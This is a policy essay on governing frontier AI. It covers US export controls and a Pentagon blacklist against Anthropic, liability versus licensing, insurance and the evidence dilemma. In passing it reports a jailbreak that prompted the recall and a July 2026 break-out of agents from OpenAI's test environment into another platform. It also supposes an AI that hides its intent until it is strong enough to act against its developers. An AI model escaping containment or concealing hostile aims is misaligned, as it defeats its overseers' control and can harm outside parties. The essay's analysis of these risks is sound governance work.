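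The government could reply that remote access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model by training its own on the model's outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as handing over its source code. Rozenshtein, by contrast, thinks the government's legal framework is plausible on its face. He thinks it fits a model's weights best, though ordinary users never receive those, and that it arguably covers dangerous outputs such as help with a cyberattack. But he doubts that it covers every use of a model.

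A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. American courts usually decline to rule on orders that are no longer in force, so the question may stay open until the government sends another such letter.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all by the same standard, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency consultation process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies.

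Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. On his account, then, imposing the licence requirement on Anthropic involved fewer agencies than granting the company a licence would have.

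### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. It had a $200 million contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred its contractors from using them in its work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

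Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first statute, which applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it.

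On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if the company meant well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treated a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Anthropic, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying its products. Anthropic told reporters it was considering further review, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

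The Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and customers can normally refuse a product whose limits they dislike. The June order went further because it took the models away from everybody. The earlier quarrel gives a reason to doubt the government's motives in June, especially since Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick shared Hegseth's motives. Lutnick's department lifted the order within three weeks, and by then the White House had also asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model.

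### Was the government regularly preventing releases?

In August, ARI claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The main evidence, apart from Anthropic's case, is that two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and at first only government-approved organisations got access. It announced a public launch for 9 July, about two weeks later, after more testing by the Commerce Department and meetings with officials.

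In mid-July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that developers had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The White House denied approving anything. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", pointing to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory licensing. Under the order's voluntary system, developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The official was formally right that OpenAI had received a request and not an order, but the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal"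 if they didn't follow the voluntary route. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

ARI was therefore right that the government was controlling releases informally, but "regularly preventing" is too strong. The public record up to August contains one recall and one restricted launch, and both models reached the public within three weeks. ARI's claim about the criteria is better supported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its framework for testing models in August and then didn't publish it.

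### Speed against fairness

The best reason to act against one company is speed. Lutnick's letter took effect the evening it arrived, while a general regulation normally requires a published draft and time for comments. If the jailbreak had really turned Fable into a weapon, a delay of several months could have been disastrous. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the government could either stretch an old law or use persuasion, which Sacks says it had tried.

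An order can also fit the facts more closely than a rule written years earlier. On 26 June, Lutnick could let named organisations use Mythos to defend critical infrastructure while he kept Fable off the market. No legislature could have written that list in advance. An order also spares other companies the expense of fixing a problem they don't have.

The original order was poorly targeted, though. The government feared foreign military intelligence, but the people who lost access included Americans and defenders of computer systems in allied countries. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique by a deadline would have addressed the problem more directly, and the company blocked it in under three weeks.

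How much the order improved safety depends on what else attackers could use. Suppose six models can help with an attack and the government recalls one. An attacker can switch to one of the other five and loses perhaps an hour. If only the recalled model can help, the order may prevent the attack. So a government that wants to act against one company should first find out whether the danger is unique to that company. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but the department didn't publish one for Fable.

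The clearest objection is unequal treatment. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic wasn't the only target, since OpenAI received a private request before a launch weeks later, but such a request does far less damage than a public recall after launch. Customers who had built Fable into their products had to find a replacement that Friday night, and Anthropic's rivals were the obvious source.

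The power also gives officials leverage over a company in matters unrelated to safety. A company that can lose its main product in ninety minutes will hesitate to criticise the government or turn down a military contract. This can happen even if no official makes a threat, which makes it hard to prove.

Other companies learned little from the June order. OpenAI could see that consulting the White House before a launch was wise, but not how strong its safeguards had to be. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. A published decision would at least have let other developers check their own models for the same weakness.

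### Orders under a general law

Congress could keep most of the speed and reduce the unfairness with a statute that sets the conditions for stopping a model and lets a court review each order. Anthropic's June statement supports a power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Under the 72-hour limit in ARI's proposal for emergency orders, Lutnick's order would have lapsed at 5:21 on Monday afternoon unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had asked, the order would have stayed in force while the court decided the case quickly, but only for a fixed period. The government would have had to show the court its evidence, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests of other models. Officials could also have ordered a particular repair instead of a recall.

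Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide before the model is taken offline. That protects a company better against a mistaken order, but a real emergency would continue while the judge considered the case. Under ARI's version, a wrongly accused company would lose at least three days of business, but when a danger can spread in hours, that seems a smaller risk than waiting for a judge.

Two federal bills contain powers of this kind: an emergency order in the FRONTIER Act and a shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act. Any law granting such a power has to specify who decides, what they must find before acting, how long the action lasts and what appeal is available. The table compares the two actions against Anthropic with ARI's proposal on these points.

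| | Commerce Department's letter | Pentagon's designation | ARI's emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Defense Secretary | Senior officials named in the law, with technical advice |
| On what finding | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Significant supply-chain risk that no less intrusive measure would reasonably address | Risk of severe harm, or severe harm already done |
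| For how long | Until further notice | Until the Pentagon or a court changes it | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more |
| What appeal | An ordinary lawsuit | A challenge in the federal appeals court | Court review of any extension, then the usual appeals |

The Pentagon's designation shows the risk of this approach. Hegseth acted under a general law that required specific findings and allowed a court to review them. The law still let him blacklist an American company over restrictions it had openly announced, because "manipulate" is a broad word. Anthropic won under the other statute, where Congress had written "an adversary". If a shutdown law required only a risk to national security, a judge would have little to check. It would be much better to require evidence that a model gives attackers serious help that they can't get from other available models. Under that test,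 Anthropic's results with eight other models would have been central to the case.

A judge with a few days to decide would also depend heavily on the government's testers. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a $10 million annual budget and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. But if the White House can influence the testers' finding as well as the shutdown order, court review protects a company much less. A shutdown law should therefore also guarantee the testers' independence and make them publish their reasons, with secrets removed.

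## When is prevention better than making companies pay afterwards?

A government could stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or it could let them release what they like and make them pay for any damage. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard way to compare the two approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). His method uses four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

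Shavell thought governments had mostly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents largely to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI can cause both ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving one customer bad tax advice, and serious hazards, such as a model helping someone spread a disease.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

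Suppose a developer could spend $500 million a year on better containment for the models it is testing. This would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, preventing an average of $800 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But the developer can lose at most its $20 billion in assets. The precaution therefore lowers its expected payments by only 0.8 percent of $20 billion, or $160 million a year, so it would rather take the risk.

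If the disaster would do only $10 billion of damage, the same precaution would prevent $80 million of harm a year. The developer could pay for all of the damage, so it would weigh the full harm against the cost of the precaution and rightly decline to take it. A regulator who required the precaution anyway would waste $420 million a year.

| Per year | Possible harm of $100 billion | Possible harm of $10 billion |
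|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm it prevents | $800 million | $80 million |
| Expected damages it saves the developer | $160 million | $80 million |
| Is it worth taking? | Yes | No |
| Would fear of a lawsuit be enough? | No | No |

The precaution is worth taking when the possible harm is above $62.5 billion, because 0.8 percent of that is $500 million. Fear of a lawsuit will persuade a developer to take the precaution only if the developer has at least $62.5 billion to lose.

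Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause also do too much of the risky activity itself. A legislature can respond by making someone who controls the company liable too, requiring the company to have a minimum amount of assets before it begins, threatening criminal punishment, or regulating safety. A safety rule works even on a company with no money, because officials base it on the harm they expect and don't have to collect anything afterwards.

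Google and Meta are worth far more than $100 billion, so in this example they would have reason to take the precaution even without a rule. They might have less reason if they could put their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets and let it go bankrupt. A younger laboratory that has spent most of its money on chips and salaries is closer to the $20 billion developer.

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. In the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the damages would be $10 trillion. Weil points out that a company that would go bankrupt at a much lower figure has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of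 the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation wouldn't be feasible. People who think such catastrophes are very unlikely will disagree that they account for most of the expected harm. But nobody can compensate the dead, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to order payment.

### What officials would have to know

The $10 billion case shows how a regulator can do harm by knowing too little. Suppose officials can't tell whether a model could cause $100 billion of damage or only $10 billion. Society loses $300 million a year if they don't require the precaution and the true figure is $100 billion, and $420 million a year if they require it and the true figure is $10 billion. They should therefore require it only if they think the $100 billion figure is at least 58 percent likely.

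Developers also differ in how much harm they could do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each company knows its own potential for harm but the regulator knows only the average, so the regulator has to set the same standard for everyone. Companies that are more dangerous than average then take too little care, and the others take too much.

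Suppose one developer could do $100 billion of damage and nine others could do $10 billion each. Requiring the precaution from all ten gains $300 million a year at the dangerous one but wastes $420 million a year at each of the others, for a net loss of almost $3.5 billion a year. Requiring it from none of them would be better, and requiring it only from the dangerous one would be best.

That assumption suits an agency inspecting thousands of factories better than one overseeing five to ten frontier developers. Examiners could study each developer and set different requirements for each one. But they would still depend on the developer for most of what they learned, since its researchers have worked with the model for months.

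Officials sometimes know more than the company. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and what step they are stuck on, while a developer can only guess. In Shavell's extension of the model, companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take, and a rule can correct for both the underestimate and the limited assets.

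Often neither side knows much. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular model will escape its developer's control. A jury judging the developer's precautions after an accident would at least know the accident had happened, but it could easily conclude that the danger had been obvious all along.

### Would anyone sue?

A company also takes less care if it expects to get away with the harm. In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

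*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm, *y* is the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of those two amounts. For society, the sum to minimise is simply *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. If the developer with $20 billion expects victims to sue only half the time, it treats a $100 billion disaster like a $10 billion one. The precaution is then worth only $80 million a year to it.

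Victims of harm from AI may not sue, either because they can't trace the harm to its source or because it is spread over too many people. A hospital whose computers have been hacked may never find out who did it, let alone which model wrote the code. Courts could in theory correct for this by raising damages. If victims identify the developer only one time in four, damages of four times the harm would give it the right incentive. But a company with $20 billion could pay for a $10 billion harm and not for the resulting $40 billion award, so raising damages would create a judgment-proof problem that didn't exist before.

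Lawsuits work better when victims can see what hurt them. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was to blame. The ruling opened a way to sue over a chatbot's design, but it doesn't establish what a developer would owe if a stranger used its model to attack someone else.

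Congress could settle more questions of AI liability by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. A law like that would make lawsuits more likely, but it couldn't make a company pay more money than it has.

Lawsuits are expensive as well. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But most of the costs of liability arise only after harm, while a regulator pays its inspectors every year. This favours lawsuits for rare,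 moderate harms. It matters little for catastrophes, because the expected damage far exceeds the cost of a few hundred inspectors.

### Paying for harm without being careless

American courts mostly apply negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts reserve this mainly for especially dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of keeping a tiger and using dynamite in construction, and would treat frontier AI development the same way.

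In a simple model, strict liability and negligence lead companies to take the same amount of care. Under strict liability, a company takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and under negligence it does the same because that frees it from paying. But under negligence the court has to work out which precautions were worth taking. That would be hard for frontier AI, where even specialists disagree about how to control a model. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls the need to prove negligence one of two main ways current law falls short.

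Liability for negligence also doesn't depend on how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose two developers are equally careful, and each model they train has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $5 billion accident that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If one trains a single model a year and the other trains four, they create $5 million and $20 million of expected harm. Under negligence neither pays anything, while under strict liability the faster developer can expect to pay four times as much. Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care. Strict liability would therefore make faster development more expensive, while the proposals for a joint slowdown try to limit speed directly.

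### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Strict liability doesn't help when the company can't pay. Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes before they happen, through punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. When a model causes harm that the developer can pay for, a court would add a sum for the much worse harm the developer had risked at the same time.

Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of an incident that does $1 billion of damage, and a 0.01 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm each year is $50 million from the incident and $100 million from the catastrophe, but the developer could never pay for the catastrophe. To make the developer's expected liability equal the full $150 million, a court would have to add $2 billion in punitive damages to the $1 billion in compensation whenever the smaller incident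 happened, since 5 percent of $3 billion is $150 million.

The July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's test environment shows how this might work. The damage was small compared with what Amodei feared from a more capable swarm of agents. Under Weil's scheme, the platform that the agents broke into could have sued OpenAI, and the court could have made OpenAI pay for some of the risk of a worse break-out.

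The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, enough on their own to bankrupt the developer in the first example. The award would probably also be unlawful. It would be twenty times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Weil considers limits on punitive damages the other main shortcoming of current law.

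A developer might also prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. If it cut the yearly chance of the $1 billion incident from 5 percent to 1 percent this way, its expected payments would fall from $150 million to $30 million, but the true expected harm would fall only to $110 million. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer pays extra only when the best way to prevent the small harm would also have made the large one less likely. This is sensible, but a court would need to understand what could cause a catastrophe that has never happened.

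There may also be no smaller incident to punish before a catastrophe. If an AI system waited to act against its developers until it was powerful enough to succeed, it would give no warning. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter companies enough if the most important dangers don't produce near misses.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard (2026), announcing a talk he was to give that February, describes a framework in which the amount of coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would address risks that insurers can't cover.

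Insurance could solve the problem of the $20 billion developer. Suppose the law required it to buy cover for the whole $100 billion. An insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay out would charge a careless developer $1 billion a year, but only $200 million if the developer had taken the precaution. Spending $500 million on containment would therefore save the developer $800 million in premiums. If the developer also stood to lose its own $20 billion, $42.5 billion of cover would be enough, because the precaution pays for itself once the total at stake reaches $62.5 billion.

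The law would have to make this insurance compulsory. A company would not choose to buy that much cover, because it gains little by insuring against losses that bankruptcy would let it avoid.

All this assumes that the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and a fully insured developer has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers therefore have reason to send in their own inspectors, which would in effect make them private regulators. They would also need to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event, which is as hard for an insurer as for an official. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has the same weak incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay.

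Some insurers might refuse to sell cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market. Vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centres and even town governments couldn't afford insurance or couldn't get it. If the law required companies to have insurance before developing frontier AI and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Insurers might refuse only because they dislike risks they can't calculate, though some people would welcome the ban and take the refusal as evidence that the activity was too dangerous.

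In the 1950s, nuclear plants could cause more harm than private insurers would cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large American reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The owners aren't liable beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear law leaves harm beyond the fund to the public, and the country also relies on a regulator that licenses every plant.

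### A centrepiece or a gap-filler?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Lawfare* that tort law could govern frontier AI only to a limited extent and should mostly fill gaps until the government brought in proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI, which is that developers create risks that fall largely on other people. The prospect of paying for harm makes a developer count those risks as its own costs, even when no official has thought of the right precaution.

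Liability has an advantage over rules because a regulator can require only the precautions it knows about, while a developer that expects to pay for harm has reason to look for better ones. The advantage is largest for harms the developer could pay for, such as most cyberattacks on a single company.

For larger harms, Weil's case depends on the punitive damages and compulsory insurance he wants to add. Legislators would have to pass most of these changes, so his version of liability is no more available today than a licensing law. The gap-filler view also has a drawback, because if new regulation takes ten years, courts applying existing law will be the main check on developers until then, and existing law doesn't make anyone pay for a harm too large to compensate.

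### Licences and approval

A licence prevents uninsurable harm more directly, because a developer that hasn't taken the required precautions may not go ahead, whatever its assets. Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal in 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate to require licences. They thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest AI activities, if there was evidence that these could cause large-scale harm and other regulation seemed inadequate. They worried that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

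Under the proposed scheme, a licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would also cover models that are stolen, or that the company uses internally before release. The developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Requiring permission this early is less common, but the United States already requires certificates for experimental aircraft, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs there must register with the government and allow inspections.

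The July break-out happened in a test environment, so requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented it. Requiring a licence to develop them might have, but only if the regulator had thought to check the containment.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a detailed procedure called approval regulation. The procedure is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and it would apply to any model above a high compute threshold.

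1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow and shows that the agreed security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises the training.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. If the regulator accepts the results, it states how the company may release the model and what safety measures must continue.

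In the example, the regulator could refuse to authorise training until the $20 billion developer had spent the $500 million on containment. But it could also require the same spending where the possible harm was only $10 billion, so how well the system works depends on how much the regulator knows.

According to the proposal itself, the difficulty is getting this knowledge. Someone has to list everything a model needs to be ready for release and find reliable experiments for each item. Aircraft engineers know how much force a wing must withstand and can bend one until it breaks, but no similar test shows whether a model will deceive its developers next year. A developer might also use a model internally without permission, and a compute threshold could cover many harmless models. Anderljung and colleagues add that a regulator without expert staff will depend on the companies it regulates,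 which makes capture more likely.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010 to support its choice of precedent. That record ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. The figure also left out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees and didn't fully understand a new control system that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator with fewer experts and a less mature science could make the same mistake more easily.

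### Private certifiers

Ball agrees that safety measures have to come before harm, but he would leave most of the checking to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them, and a developer could choose whether to join one. The organisation would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law for harm its customers caused by misusing its models. The idea draws on a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

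The protection is meant to be valuable because Ball thinks tort law is a poor fit for frontier AI development. He accepts that courts can adapt the law to new harms as they appear, and he often prefers this to writing rules about imagined harms. But he doesn't want judges and juries without technical knowledge to set the first standards for frontier AI in whichever cases happen to reach them. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If someone built a careless product on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the obvious target even if it had contributed little to the harm. And developers of open-weight models could always have kept tighter control by not publishing the weights, so a negligence rule might make them liable for almost any misuse.

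Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a criminal uses electricity, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company adds nothing to the fraudster's skill, while a model might supply the expertise that makes an attack possible. Ball himself lists resisting jailbreaks and watching for illegal requests among the safety tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

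A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as an escape during testing, so the protection wouldn't have covered OpenAI in July. If the commission revoked a lax certifier's licence, every company that certifier had approved would lose protection, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

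Ball's system has trouble preventing uninsurable harm, though, because joining is voluntary. Suppose a customer's misuse would cause the $100 billion disaster in the first example. Without certification, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion, an average loss of $200 million a year. If a certifier demanded the $500 million precaution, protection from that loss wouldn't be enough to make joining worthwhile. The certificate would have to be worth another $300 million a year, through protection against smaller lawsuits or through customers who insisted on it. Ball does expect corporate customers to value certification highly.

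A lenient certifier might require only paperwork costing $50 million. The developer would then join, the risk would stay at 1 percent, and victims would have lost the right to sue unless one of the exceptions applied. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to harms below a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that ceiling, the developer could lose the protection entirely, or courts could presume that it had been careful unless the victims proved otherwise. Losing the protection would restore lawsuits for the largest harms, but the developer can't pay for those. Compulsory certification would be safer for such harms, and would turn certification into a privately run licence.

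### Using rules and lawsuits together

Shavell's model usually favours combining rules with lawsuits. A rule sets a minimum level of precaution for every company, and the prospect of lawsuits leads the more dangerous ones to do more. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, so the safer companies spend less on precautions they don't need.

This works only if the dangerous companies have enough to lose from lawsuits. If their assets are too small, or their victims too unlikely to sue, none of them will do more than the rule requires. The regulator should then set the rule as strictly as if lawsuits didn't exist. A legislature could therefore leave a $10 billion harm mostly to the courts when the developer is worth $200 billion. But the possibility of lawsuits can't justify a weak safety rule for a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer or leave nobody to compensate.

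The combination also fails if following the rule protects a company from lawsuits. Ball notes that many American states have given companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product or they complied with federal standards. With such a defence, a developer has no financial reason to do more than the regulator requires, even if it knows about a danger the regulator has missed. If Congress wants lawsuits to make up for what the regulator doesn't know, the licensing law should explicitly allow victims to sue the developer of an approved model.

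## How much evidence should come before regulation?

Rules and lawsuits both work better when someone understands the danger, but nobody fully understands the dangers of a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in England described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but can't foresee most of its effects. Once the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time traffic and suburbs mattered more than dust, towns depended on cars.

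Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. If officials act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments and makes no policy recommendations.

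AI is changing faster than cars did, which makes the problem harder. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, in about a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. At that pace, the length of these tasks would more than double in the nine months between the signing of New York's amended RAISE Act and its effective date.

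### When does it pay to wait?

In a hypothetical example, a new AI capability has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If the danger is real, it will cause a single loss of 200 in one of two periods unless a rule prevents it. The rule costs 10 per period. By the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the danger is real.

A government that acts now pays 10 in the first period. It keeps the rule for the second period only if the danger is real, which adds 20 percent of 10, or 2. Acting now therefore costs 12 on average.

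A government that waits avoids the burden of a rule at first, but the danger may strike before the rule is in place. If there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, and a real danger strikes early 30 percent of the time, the expected early loss is 20 percent of 30 percent of 200, or 12. There is also a 14 percent chance that the danger is real but doesn't strike early, in which case the government brings in the rule for the second period. This adds 1.4, so the total expected loss from waiting is 13.4, and it is better to act.

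If a real danger strikes early only 20 percent of the time, the expected early loss falls to 8 and the later rule adds 1.6. Waiting then has a total expected loss of 9.6 and is the better choice. The two policies have equal expected losses when the chance that a real danger strikes early is about 26 percent.

All this assumes that the government can repeal the rule after a false alarm. If it can't, acting now costs 10 in both periods whatever anyone learns, and waiting is better in both cases.

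| Policy | A real danger strikes early 30% of the time | A real danger strikes early 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, repeal after a false alarm | 12 | 12 |
| Act now with a permanent rule | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for the evidence | 13.4 | 9.6 |

The danger is equally likely in both columns, so two people can agree about how likely it is and still disagree about whether to act, because one expects more warning. If a rule is permanent, the chance that the danger strikes early would have to exceed 47 percent to justify acting now. A government that can easily undo a rule needs much less evidence to adopt it.

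A rule may be permanent in practice even if a legislature could easily repeal it. Auditors earn fees from it, and companies that it shields from newcomers will lobby to keep it. The technology can also be permanent, because a developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them. A government that waits may therefore lose the option of acting later.

Waiting also works only if the government is ready to act once it learns that a danger is real. If writing the rule and hiring inspectors takes the whole second period, every real danger causes its full loss, and waiting results in a loss of 40.

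### Why a faster technology might need a slower start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this choice much more fully. Their economy has many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Misuse does more damage when the technology is more capable.

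A planner acting for society lets an industry switch when the yearly gain exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the paper's main example these start at 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent. An industry should therefore wait if being stuck would cost more than 200 times what it gains in a year.

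Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the probability of one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The planner therefore lets the safest industries adopt the new technology first and the others follow at an increasing pace. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, then by the paper's formula only about 3 percent of industries use it after 20 years, 29 percent after 30, and all of them after about 40.

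In the paper's most surprising result, full adoption takes almost 60 years if growth rises to 3.8 percent. A technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster, so being unable to stop using it does more harm. And when its benefits would be enormous and last a very long time, starting a few years late loses only a small share of them. The result holds only when damages are large. If an industry would still gain from the technology after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

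Without regulation, companies switch to AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Industries may also switch in the wrong order. For example, flooding social media with disinformation might be terrible for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems. A simpler policy would let low-risk industries choose when to switch and make the riskiest ones wait until a set date.

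The model's 40-year figure for AI's spread depends on values that Acemoglu and Lensman chose, so it doesn't show that AI should take that long. They set the starting probability of harm at 20 percent, twice the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, to include lesser harms too. They also chose the share of industries that can't switch back, and they stress that empirical researchers still need to measure such quantities.

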